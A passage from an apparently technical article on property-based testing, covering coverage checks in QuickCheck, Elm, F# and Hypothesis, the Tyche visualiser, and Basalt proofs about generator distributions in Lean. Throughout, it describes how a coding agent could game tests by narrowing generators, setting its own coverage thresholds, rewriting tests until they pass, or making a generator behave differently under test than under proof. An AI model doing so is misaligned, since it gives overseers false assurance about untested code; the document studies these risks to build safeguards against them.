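    else property (ordered (insert x xs))
```

QuickCheck records a requirement only when a test runs the `cover` call. If no list has five elements, it records no requirements. In both the 2.12 source code and the newer source code, QuickCheck accepts coverage when every recorded requirement is met, so it also accepts coverage when there are none.

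As a result, a generator that produces no long lists passes, while one that produces a single long list in 100 tests fails, because 1% is far below the required share. With the filter from the previous section, 69% of runs would pass because their first 100 tests would include no long list. If `cover` came before the `if`, with `length xs >= 5` as its condition, almost every run would fail at the first check.

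Filters cause a different problem, because QuickCheck calculates the share among the inputs that remain after filtering. Suppose an agent adds a filter to the quicksort test that discards lists with duplicates. If the test requires 20% of its lists to contain a duplicate, it now fails after 200 tests. But if it only requires 20% to contain a number above 50, it passes.

A build script that collects the label counts can guard against several of these edits. It can keep its own list of labels and minimum shares in a file the agent can't change, and stop the build if a label is missing or too rare. The script still relies on the condition that defines each label, so the reviewer should protect those conditions too.

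### Features that have to occur together

A generator can meet every coverage requirement and still never combine the features that trigger a bug. Suppose a sorting function fails only on lists that are long, contain a duplicate and include a negative number. The generator gives each feature to 10% of its lists, independently, and the test requires each in at least 5%. All three coverage checks pass, usually after 800 or 1,600 tests, but only one list in a thousand has all three features.

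An ordinary run of 100 tests misses this bug 90% of the time. The coverage check helps a little by making the run longer, since 800 tests miss it 45% of the time. But the features may not be independent. If half the generated lists are long with distinct values and half are short with duplicates, both labels reach 50% but no list has both features.

About half of the seeded bugs in PBT-Bench likewise need several conditions at once.

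Combinatorial coverage addresses this by counting how many of the possible combinations of values occur in at least one test, for every small group of features, such as every pair. Ten yes-or-no features form 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so covering all pairs takes far fewer tests than trying all 1,024 combinations of the ten features. The sorting bug above needs three features, so a set of tests could cover every pair and still miss it, but covering every group of three would be enough.

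This method originally applied to inputs with a fixed list of settings. *Do Judge a Test by its Cover* (Goldstein, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) extends it to structured data such as lists and trees. The paper also uses it to select randomly generated inputs that add new combinations, so that finding bugs takes fewer tests.

A programmer can get part of the benefit with QuickCheck's existing functions by recording the combination as a single value:

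```haskell
tabulate "features" [show (length xs >= 5, nub xs /= xs, any (< 0) xs)] $
coverTable "features" [("(True,True,True)", 2)] $
```

These lines, placed before the property, require 2% of the lists to have all three features. The generator above would fail after about 3,200 tests, and somebody would have to write one that combines the features more often. Each test adds exactly one entry to this table, so the problem with related entries doesn't arise.

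Combinatorial coverage requires a combination of features to occur at least once, which is enough if every input with that combination triggers the bug. If only some of them do, requiring a minimum share of inputs to have the combination is more useful. With either method, the tester has to leave out impossible combinations, such as an empty list with a duplicate, because no generator can produce them.

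### Who should write the requirement

The agent that wrote the generator shouldn't set the generator's coverage requirements. It could run the generator, read the table of labels and choose numbers slightly below those shown. The test would then pass however poor the generator was. For the million-value generator, the table would show no duplicates, so the agent might never think of requiring any.

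Like the labels, the requirements should come from the specification and be written by someone who hasn't yet seen the generator. This could be the person who decides what the function is for, or a separate agent like Sion and April's verifier. If the function must sort any list of integers, lists with duplicates, negative numbers, no elements or many elements are all valid, and each should have a label. Limits stated in the documentation and bugs the project has already fixed suggest further labels. Whoever sets a label's percentage should also write its condition.

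The specification doesn't set how common each kind of input should be, but the number of tests can guide the choice. A share of 3% is enough for 100 tests only if every list with a duplicate triggers the bug. If only a tenth of such lists do, the share has to be about 30%. The generator should produce about twice the required share, because chance decides the result when the actual share is too close to the required one.

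If a coding agent can't edit the coverage requirements, it can safely have more freedom to change the generator. It can repair invalid inputs or speed up a slow generator, and the build fails if it removes a required kind of input. The agent could still narrow the generator in ways that no label describes, so reviewers should keep reading changes to the generator, especially new filters.

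## Checks on generated inputs in Elm, F# and Python

`checkCoverage` is part of one Haskell library, and other languages don't always have an equivalent. Elm's test library includes a similar check. In F#, Patrick Stevens built a rougher one from two counters. Python's Hypothesis can report what kinds of input a test used, but it can't require a minimum share of any kind.

### Elm: a minimum share for each length

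Elm is a language for web applications, and its test library calls generators "fuzzers". The library's `Test.Distribution` module lets programmers test whether their fuzzers "generate interesting cases often enough", in the words of the forum announcement *Elm-test distributions*. The test below sorts lists into five classes by length and requires a minimum percentage for each:

```elm
hasLength low high xs =
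    List.length xs >= low && List.length xs <= high

reverseTest =
    Test.fuzzWith
        { runs = 100
        , distribution =
            Test.expectDistribution
                [ ( atLeast 2, "empty", hasLength 0 0 )
                , ( atLeast 2, "one element", hasLength 1 1 )
                , ( atLeast 10, "2 to 4", hasLength 2 4 )
                , ( atLeast 10, "5 to 9", hasLength 5 9 )
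                , ( atLeast 20, "10 or more", \xs -> List.length xs >= 10 )
                ]
        }
        lists
        "reversing twice gives back the list"
        (\xs -> reverse (reverse xs) |> Expect.equal xs)
```

If a class makes up less than its required share of the inputs, the test fails, even if the property held for every input. Elm uses a sequential Wilson test like QuickCheck's, so it may draw more than 100 lists before reaching a result. With `reportDistribution` in place of `expectDistribution`, Elm only prints the shares.

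Suppose the generator `lists` draws every length from 0 to 19 equally often, and an agent then caps the length:

| Length | Required | 0 to 19 | Capped at 9 | Capped at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2% | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| One element | 2% | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| 2 to 4 | 10% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| 5 to 9 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 or more | 20% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Result | | Pass | Fail | Pass |

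The cap at 9 stops the build because the last class needs lists of at least 10 elements. The cap at 14 passes the coverage check because lists of 10 to 14 elements are enough to fill that class. If the code fails only on lists of 15 or more elements, the capped test can't find the bug, and the coverage check doesn't show that those lists are missing. A sixth class for lists of 15 or more would catch the cap at 14, but not a cap at 17.

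### F#: two counters and a flaky test

In *Metatesting your property-based tests*, Stevens tests a set implementation that stores runs of consecutive whole numbers as intervals. His property is that checking whether a set built from a list contains a given number should give the same answer as searching the list.

His first version of the set has a bug that drops existing intervals when it adds a new one further along. Because the set can lose numbers but never gains any, the property fails only when the tested number is in the list but missing from the set. FsCheck found such a case after eight tests and shrank it to the list [-3, 0] and the number -3. A generator that only produced numbers outside the list would have missed the bug no matter how many tests ran.

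To guard against this, Stevens counts positive cases, where the list contains the number, and negative cases. After the run, ordinary assertions check that there was at least one of each and that more than 10% of cases were positive. An F# property can change a counter defined outside it, so this takes only a few extra lines and no knowledge of FsCheck. When he ran it, the test failed because only 8% of cases were positive. Stevens calls the test flaky, because another run of the same generator could have passed.

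With 100 inputs, the check fails whenever ten or fewer are positive. If the draws are independent, the chance of this depends on the generator's true share as follows:

| True share of positive cases | Chance that the check fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 8% | 82% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 12% | 33% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

A generator with a true share of 12% meets the requirement but still fails one run in three. Stevens' eight positive cases are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so they don't settle which row applies. The check passes or fails after 100 inputs, however unclear the evidence is, whereas `checkCoverage` would have kept generating inputs given the same eight cases.

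Stevens fixes this by changing the generator so that the list contains the number about half the time. The last row is his calculation of the remaining risk. A 10% threshold would also be safe for the quicksort generator that draws from 0 to 99. It produces duplicates in 37% of its lists, so it would fail less than once in a billion runs.

So the bare threshold is unreliable only when the true share is close to the required minimum. It catches a fully narrowed generator every time after only 100 inputs, while `checkCoverage` needs 400 to reject a label that never appears when the requirement is 10%. The bare threshold may be the better choice for a team that can keep its generators far above the minimum.

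When Stevens added checks on generated inputs to an internal project, he found several parts of its public interface that the property tests never exercised.

### What Hypothesis reports and what it stops

A Hypothesis test can call `event()` to attach a label to an input. Hypothesis reports each label's share only if someone runs the tests with `--hypothesis-show-statistics`, and the shares are easy to misread. In an example from Hypothesis, a test of even numbers labels each one by its remainder after division by 3. The three labels have shares of 31%, 29% and 16%, which add up to 76% because they are percentages of all 132 attempts, including 32 that Hypothesis discarded. Among the 100 numbers the test checked, the shares were 41%, 38% and 21%.

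Hypothesis can count events from inputs that a test later discards, whereas QuickCheck leaves discarded inputs out of its tables. The order of the event call and the filter therefore matters more in Hypothesis. If a quicksort test calls `event("has a duplicate")` and then filters out lists with duplicates, the statistics can include many such lists even though the test checked none of them.

Hypothesis stops a test that filters out too many inputs, using its `filter_too_much` health check, although the developers describe health checks as proactive warnings. Debian's *test_health_checks.py*, an old copy of one of Hypothesis's own test files, includes a strategy that rejects its first 199 inputs. Hypothesis responds with a health-check error, without running the test body.

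As a second safeguard, Hypothesis raises an `Unsatisfiable` error when it gives up looking for valid inputs. It used to give up after ten attempts for each input in the budget. According to Hypothesis' *Changelog*, since version 6.151.3 (January 2026) it gives up only at 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs would pass the filter. If no input passes, that takes about 459 attempts. If a programmer suppresses the health check, the remaining safeguard is weak, because a filter that lets 5% of inputs through would almost never trigger the error.

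Hypothesis has no required-coverage check, and neither safeguard serves as one. The documentation lists health checks for slow generation, oversized inputs, heavy filtering and several kinds of misuse, but none for a missing kind of input. No setting lets a project require a minimum share of a given kind of input, and the changelog records no such feature up to version 6.152.5 (May 2026). This fits the developers' view that the library should choose the distribution, but it leaves projects with no standard way to notice that someone has narrowed the domain.

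### Edits that leave no discards

The `shorten` function from the section on Agentic-PBT fails for widths of 0, 1 and 2. An agent could exclude those widths in four ways:

| Edit | What Hypothesis counts | Filter warning |
|---|---|---|
| `st.integers(3, 99)` | 100 passing inputs, no discards | No |
| `st.integers(0, 99).filter(lambda w: w >= 3)` | Probably the same | No |
| `assume(width >= 3)` | 100 passing inputs and some discards | Unlikely |
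| `if width < 3: return` | 100 passing inputs, no discards | No |

The range edit produces no discards because the strategy never draws the missing widths. A safeguard that counts discards therefore can't detect it, however much of the domain the edit removes. With `st.integers(50, 50)`, the test would check only one width and still have no discards.

The second edit is written as a filter, but Hypothesis often rewrites simple filters to draw suitable values directly. The fourth is worse than a filter because Hypothesis counts an early return as a passing test, so skipped inputs use up test runs without testing anything. The Hypothesis tutorial calls this pattern a "bad plan".

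One easy safeguard is the `@example` decorator, which makes Hypothesis try a chosen input before it generates any. With `@example("0", 0)` above `test_shorten`, the test would still fail after the range edit, because explicit examples don't come from the strategy. But this covers only inputs somebody thought to write down, and `assume()` or an early return inside the test would still skip them.

### A coverage check in a few lines of Python

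Stevens' method works in Python too. This version tests a sort and requires more than 10% of the lists to contain a duplicate:

```python
def test_sort():
    counts = Counter()

    @given(st.lists(st.integers()) | st.lists(st.integers(0, 9)))
    def check(xs):
        counts["all"] += 1
        counts["duplicate"] += len(set(xs)) < len(xs)
        assert qsort(xs) == sorted(xs)

    check()
    assert counts["duplicate"] > 0.1 * counts["all"]
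```

The strategy mixes general lists with lists of small numbers, which often repeat. Adding `unique=True` to both halves would now fail the test.

The counting lines belong directly above the assertion about the code, after any filter or early return, so that they count only inputs the test checks. The threshold check has to stay outside the inner function. If it were inside, the result for one list would depend on the lists before it, and Hypothesis raises an error when the same input fails once and then passes.

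The threshold has the same weakness as Stevens', and two more that come from Hypothesis. One is that Hypothesis partly reuses earlier inputs, so its inputs aren't independent. In an extreme case, inputs might come in groups of four that either all contained a duplicate or all lacked one. A run of 100 would then contain only as much information as 25 independent inputs. With a true share of 20%, the chance of a false failure would rise from 0.6% to about 10%. Copying QuickCheck's statistical test into Python wouldn't solve this, because that test also assumes independence.

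The true share isn't fixed either. It depends partly on constants in the code under test, and Hypothesis's developers change the distribution whenever they think it will find more bugs. In December 2025 they added `__proto__`, the name behind the bug in Kiro's storage test, to the strings that Hypothesis sometimes tries, and in January 2026 they made powers of two more common. Upgrading Hypothesis can therefore move a share across the threshold even if the strategy hasn't changed.

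On a build server the check won't look flaky, because Hypothesis repeats the same inputs there by default. The result still depends on chance, since Hypothesis draws a new sample after each edit to the test function. If the true share is 8% and the draws behave as if independent, each new version has about an 18% chance of passing, and there is an 86% chance that at least one of ten versions passes. An agent that keeps rewriting a test until it passes could therefore get past the threshold without intending to.

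As with `checkCoverage`, a threshold far below the usual share avoids most accidental failures, and running more inputs helps too. A minimum of 2% for a kind of input that normally makes up 30% would still catch an edit that removes that kind completely.

The tools differ most in what happens when a required kind of input disappears:

| Tool | Result when the generator stops producing it | Main weakness |
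|---|---|---|
| Elm's `expectDistribution` | The build stops | Checks only the classes somebody defined |
| Stevens' counters in F# | The build stops | Flaky near the threshold |
| Hypothesis' `event()` | The label is missing from an optional report | Somebody has to request and read the report |
| Hypothesis' filter safeguards | Nothing, unless heavy filtering caused it | Ignore which inputs are missing |
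| Counters in a Hypothesis test | The build stops | Dependent inputs and a changing distribution |

### Tyche: charts of what a generator produces

When a report is the only evidence, it should be easy to read. Users of property-based testing interviewed by Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) complained that they had little visible feedback on how effective their tests were. *Tyche* (Goldstein, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that charts a test's inputs in a web page or beside the code in an editor.

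Tyche's first chart divides the inputs into valid and invalid, and into unique and duplicate. Other charts show the size of the inputs, any feature the tester has recorded with `event()`, the code the test has covered so far, and the running time. Clicking a bar lists the inputs it represents. In the paper's example, a test generates red–black trees, a kind of search tree, and filters out invalid ones. The size chart clearly shows that most of the remaining trees are empty.

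In an online study, 40 participants ranked three generators for each of four tests by how likely the generators were to find bugs. They used Tyche for two of the tests, and Hypothesis' statistics and a list of inputs for the other two. The researchers determined the correct order with Etna, which measures how well generators find seeded bugs. Participants made significantly fewer mistakes with Tyche on three of the four tests, where the median number of wrong comparisons fell from one to zero. On the fourth test almost everyone did well, probably because Hypothesis already warned that fewer than 10% of the inputs from the worst generator satisfied the test's assumptions.

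This is decent evidence that charts help people compare generators. But 24 of the participants were students, and the researchers had already chosen which features to record. Someone reviewing an agent's test would have to choose those features or check the agent's choice. The participants' confidence also did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

A narrowed generator can look excellent in the first chart. Goldstein and colleagues describe the ideal as a chart filled entirely by unique inputs that passed, and the quicksort test with `unique=True` would come close to that. The absence of lists with duplicates would show only in a feature chart, and only if somebody had recorded that feature. The first chart is better at revealing extreme cases, such as a generator that produces the same empty tree every time.

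Tyche also exposed bugs in Hypothesis. Users noticed odd charts for their tests, and the developers traced them to the library. One bug artificially limited the size of inputs and another badly skewed their distribution, so a generator can be too narrow even if the user didn't restrict it.

The data behind the charts may be more useful to a build script than the charts. Tyche reads a format called OpenPBTStats, in which each line contains a printed copy of one input and records whether it passed, failed or was discarded. Hypothesis can write this format, and Goldstein and colleagues needed about 100 lines of code to add it to QuickCheck. The thesis *Demystifying Property-Based Testing through Evaluation & Visualization* extends Tyche to two more libraries, QCheck and RackCheck.

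A script that the coding agent can't edit could read these lines, ignore discarded inputs, and count the printed lists that contain duplicates, so it wouldn't need the agent's labels or counters. It would still miss inputs that an early return skipped, because Hypothesis records those as passed.

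## Basalt: proving what a generator will produce

Labels, coverage checks and charts are all used to evaluate a generator from a sample of the inputs it produces. A sample can show whether at least 20% of lists contain a duplicate, but it can't prove that the generator can produce every valid input. If no long list appears, the generator may be unable to produce one, or may do so only rarely. If one does appear, that proves only that the generator can produce that particular list, and infinitely many others remain unchecked.

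Sampling is also impractical for confirming that a very rare case has at least a stated probability. If a case should come up once in a billion draws, a tester needs about three billion draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in two billion.

*Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) proves such facts from the generator's code instead. Its library, Basalt, works in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs.

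The Basalt paper mentions a case from *Random Testing For Language Design* (2018), Leonidas Lampropoulos's doctoral thesis, in which a generator missed a large part of the input space it was supposed to cover. The generator produced inputs for testing information-flow control, which stops secret data from affecting what an outsider can see. The test starts a machine in two states that look the same to the outsider and checks that they still look the same afterwards. Two independent random states would rarely match, so *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) describes generating one random state and varying it to get the other. This can reach every valid pair "when implemented correctly". But if, for example, the generator never varied one secret part of the machine, the two states would always agree there, and the test couldn't catch a leak from that part. A sample of the pairs would look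 normal unless somebody had thought to label those that differ in that part.

### One piece of code with two readings

Every random decision in a Basalt generator comes from one operation, `choose`, which picks a whole number from a range. The generator below produces natural numbers. It uses `oneOf` to pick one of two branches with equal probability:

```lean
def genNat [Generator G] : G Nat :=
  oneOf [
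    fun () => return 0,
    fun () => do
      let n ← genNat
      return (n + 1)
  ]
partial_fixpoint
```

During testing, Lean runs this code as an ordinary program that draws pseudorandom numbers. For a proof, Lean reads the same code as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible output. For instance, `choose 5 10` gives each number from 5 to 10 a probability of 1/6. When one random step follows another, the probability of a final output b is

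P(b) = Σₐ P(a) · P(b | a)

where the sum runs over every value a that the earlier step can give. The probabilities of all outputs may add up to less than 1, in which case the shortfall is the chance that the generator never finishes.

`genNat` returns 0 half the time. To return n + 1, it has to take the other branch and get n from its recursive call, so P(n + 1) is half of P(n). It therefore returns n with probability 1/2^(n+1).

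### Sound, complete and still a poor generator

In Basalt, a programmer can prove that a generator is sound and complete, the two qualities requested in Agentic-PBT's prompt. A generator is sound if every invalid value has a probability of zero, and complete if every valid value has a probability above zero.

If every natural number is valid, `genNat` meets both requirements. But it rarely produces a number of any size:

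| Output | Probability per input | Chance of at least one in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 50% | above 99.99% |
| Above 5 | 1.6% | 79% |
| Above 10 | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| Above 30 | 1 in 2.1 billion | 1 in 21 million |

A completeness proof therefore rules out a narrowed generator but not a biased one. Tjoa and colleagues show a list generator with the same design, in which half the lists are empty and half of the rest have one element. Without a size limit, it would produce a list of more than fifty elements about once in 2 × 10¹⁵ draws, or about once in 70 years at a million lists per second. It would almost never expose the reversing function that fails on long lists.

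Earlier proof tools deliberately left probabilities out. *Foundational Property-Based Testing*, the basis for a version of QuickCheck in the Coq proof assistant, covers only which outcomes have a non-zero probability. *The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues, 2025) presents Palamedes, a tool that takes a definition of valid inputs and builds a generator and a proof that it is sound and complete. Palamedes is designed to get the set of values right first and leaves tuning their probabilities to a later step. According to Ng and colleagues, it will produce a generator of natural numbers as skewed as `genNat`.

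### Guarantees about the distribution

Because Basalt's proofs include probabilities, they can expose such problems. Another of Ng and colleagues' examples generates heaps, which are trees in which no value is smaller than the one above it. Half the time, the generator returns an empty heap. Otherwise it picks a root value and generates two smaller heaps below it in the same way. They proved the following:

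| Question | Answer for the heap generator |
|---|---|
| Is every output a valid heap? | Yes |
| Can every valid heap occur? | Yes |
| How often is the heap empty? | Exactly half the time |
| Does the generator finish? | Yes, with probability 1 |
| How many random choices can one heap take? | At most 3 × its size + the sum of its values + 1 |
| How many choices does a heap take on average? | There is no finite average |

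Sampling could never produce the last answer, because any sample of finished heaps has a finite average. Each call to the generator makes two further calls half the time, or one on average. The expected number of calls is therefore 1 at every level of the tree, so the expected total is infinite. Most heaps are tiny, but a rare enormous one could stall a test run.

### A minimum probability, proved step by step

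The sorted-list test from the section on `checkCoverage` required 30% of its lists to have five or more elements. One of the generators that Ng and colleagues use for speed measurements would meet that requirement. At each step, it stops with probability 1/10. Otherwise it appends the sum of the previous element and a number from `genNat`.

Let a(k) be the probability that the list has at least k elements. The proof could go as follows:

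1. Show that the generator finishes with probability 1. Every finished list has at least zero elements, so a(0) = 1.
2. Replace the generator's name with its definition, which adds an element with probability 9/10 and then calls the generator again for the rest of the list.
3. A list with at least k + 1 elements needs that branch, followed by a rest with at least k elements. This holds whatever the previous element was, so a(k + 1) = 9/10 × a(k).
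4. Apply the rule five times. This gives a(5) = 0.9⁵, or 59%.

The proof isn't really necessary for this requirement, because `checkCoverage` would usually accept the generator after 100 or 200 tests. But by the same argument, the probability of generating a list of at least 200 elements is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion. Proving this is no harder, while confirming it by sampling would take billions of draws.

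Ng and colleagues' proof that half the heaps are empty is similar but simpler. It takes two Lean commands, one to replace the generator's name with its definition and one to average over the two branches. For harder proofs, they provide a command called `walk`, which works through the generator's code and leaves only facts about the values to prove. For example, to prove that neither of two numbers drawn from 5 to 10 exceeds 20, the programmer only has to show that a number between 5 and 10 is at most 20.

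### Whether the proved code is the code that runs

A proof about a distribution is useful only if the running program draws from that distribution. Ng and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness. The same code defines both the distribution and the program, so the two would normally agree, but Lean technically allows a generator to detect which way it is being interpreted and behave differently in each case. An agent could in principle exploit this by capping lists at fifty elements only when the tests run. Its completeness proof would still be valid, but for the uncapped generator rather than the one used in the tests.

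Ng and colleagues check faithfulness in three steps:

1. They compare the C code that supplies pseudorandom numbers with a model of it in Lean. For 1,000 random seeds, they check that both give the same 100 numbers. They also require the generator to run in a single thread.
2. They assume that these numbers behave like independent, perfectly random ones. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true of any such source, but the one they use is a good approximation.
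3. They prove, separately for each generator, that running it on perfectly random numbers gives the distribution used in the proofs. The `walk` command automates this.

The capped generator would fail at step 3. The whole chain isn't a proof, because the other two steps rest on a test and an assumption. For example, completeness can't strictly hold for the running program, because the source of pseudorandom numbers has finitely many internal states, so `genNat` can return only finitely many different numbers. This hardly matters in practice, because the numbers it can't reach would almost never come up.

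### Cedar: replacing a generator that took six months

Cedar is a language for authorization policies, which specify who may do what in an application. Its developers maintain a production version in Rust and a formally verified model in Lean, and test whether the two behave the same. They need valid policies as inputs, but random text is almost never valid.

The team's hand-written generator took about six months to reach a working draft of 5,400 lines. They then changed it in 39 of the next 41 months. Ng and colleagues tried to replace it with one produced by Specimen, a tool that derives generators from logical rules for valid data. Claude Opus 5.0 translated Cedar's validity checker into 159 of these rules, called relations, and proved that each matched the original code. Specimen then derived about 54,500 lines of generators and supporting code from the relations in 57 seconds.

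Specimen also proves soundness and completeness automatically. In Specimen, completeness means that the generator can produce any given valid input if its size parameter is set large enough. A run at a small size can still exclude valid inputs, just as QuickCheck's default sizes exclude lists of a hundred elements, so a reviewer has to check the size used in the tests as well as the theorem.

Cedar's developers had often adjusted their generator to control the size of the inputs it produced, so Ng and colleagues used a language model to prove limits on that size. Some of these limits apply to schemas, which define the kinds of users, actions and resources in an application. Each permitted combination of the three is a request environment, and Cedar checks a policy once for each environment. The team proved that a generated schema never has more request environments than a configurable limit.

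A generator could meet that limit by always producing a single request environment, which would be a severe form of narrowing. Ng and colleagues therefore also proved that, among schemas with at least two entity types (kinds of user or resource), at least 5/18, or about 28%, have more than one request environment. This holds if the limit is at least 2 and the limit on the size of basic data is at least 1. At that rate, ten such schemas would include at least one with multiple request environments with probability 96%. However, this theorem doesn't establish how often the generator produces schemas with two or more entity types.

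They proved other limits in the same way. In one mode, the average number of groups above each entity type grows no faster than the logarithm of a size parameter. They also proved a limit on how deeply expressions can nest.

### Strata: generators and proofs written by a language model

Strata is a language between ordinary programming languages, such as Python, and tools that prove facts about programs. Ng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.0 to write generators of well-typed Strata programs from scratch, and the proofs about them. The generators are sound and complete under some side conditions. The team also proved lower bounds on the probability of generating nested statements, such as loops, and upper bounds on their expected number.

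Letting a model write the proofs is less risky than letting it write the tests, because Lean rejects an invalid proof. If the build also rejects unproved placeholders and new axioms, a reviewer has to read only the theorem and the definitions it relies on, not the proof. Ng and colleagues report that humans extensively reviewed all the code that AI wrote.

The paper doesn't give the working time, but the length of the proofs roughly indicates the effort. The model wrote its early proofs before `walk` existed, and they repeated nearly the same argument for each combination of size and type. Rewriting them with `walk` and related tools removed more than 4,000 lines. The soundness proof for the expression generator shrank by about 90%.

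The attempt to prove a limit on loops exposed a design problem in the generator, which used one size parameter for both the depth of nesting and the number of statements in each nested block. If a block of size 10 can hold ten statements, each containing a block of size 9, and so on, the number of possible statements grows like 10 × 9 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million. The best limit the team could prove on the expected number of loops grew factorially with the size. They redesigned the generator to limit the length of nested blocks separately, and could then prove limits that don't depend on the size. The team normally runs the generator at small sizes, where sampling might never have revealed the problem.

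The team used these generators to test 157 properties, including 19 that checked the testing tools themselves, and found 37 bugs. Nine of the bugs were in specifications, and the team found some of those while trying to prove the generators correct. A failed proof, like a failed test, can mean that the definition of a valid input is wrong.

Another bug appeared when Strata printed a function and read it back. A type variable (a placeholder for a type) could follow the function's name in angle brackets, as in `foo<s>`. Strata failed to read this because it also used `<s` as a comparison symbol. The bug affected only type variables whose names began with "s", so a generator that always named them `a` and `b` would have missed it.

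Ng and colleagues don't compare these generators with unproved ones on the same code, so the bugs show that the generators are useful, but not how much the proofs contributed.

### What somebody still has to choose

A proof can't correct a bad definition of valid input. If an agent defines a valid list as one with at most fifty elements, a generator with the same cap is provably sound and complete. The definition therefore needs the same protection from the coding agent as a coverage requirement does.

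Basalt can prove that a generator falls short of a target distribution, but it doesn't choose the target or repair the generator. Tjoa and colleagues point out that developers may not know which distribution is best. Larger inputs often expose more bugs, but smaller ones sometimes work better. Their tuning method can favour varied, valid inputs without a more specific target. In one example, a generator of small programs initially produced ill-typed programs 66% of the time and programs that return true or false 25% of the time. After tuning, ill-typed programs and programs of any single type each made up at most 0.5% of the output. In their benchmarks, tuning for variety and validity made bug-finding 3.1 to 7.4 times faster.

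In some cases, no practical generator can meet the ideal. According to Ng and colleagues, *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some conditions on the input rule out any efficient generator that produces only valid inputs. A tester then has to filter a broader generator or leave out some valid inputs. Narrowing can therefore be reasonable, but the tester should state which inputs are missing.

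Even a suitable target can miss the feature that triggers an unknown bug. In the sorted-list example, 59% of the generated lists provably have five or more elements. But the generator uses `genNat` for the gaps between neighbouring elements, so a gap above 30 appears in only about one list in 265 million. If `insert` failed only on lists with such a gap, the test would almost certainly pass, even though the theorem about length would still be true.
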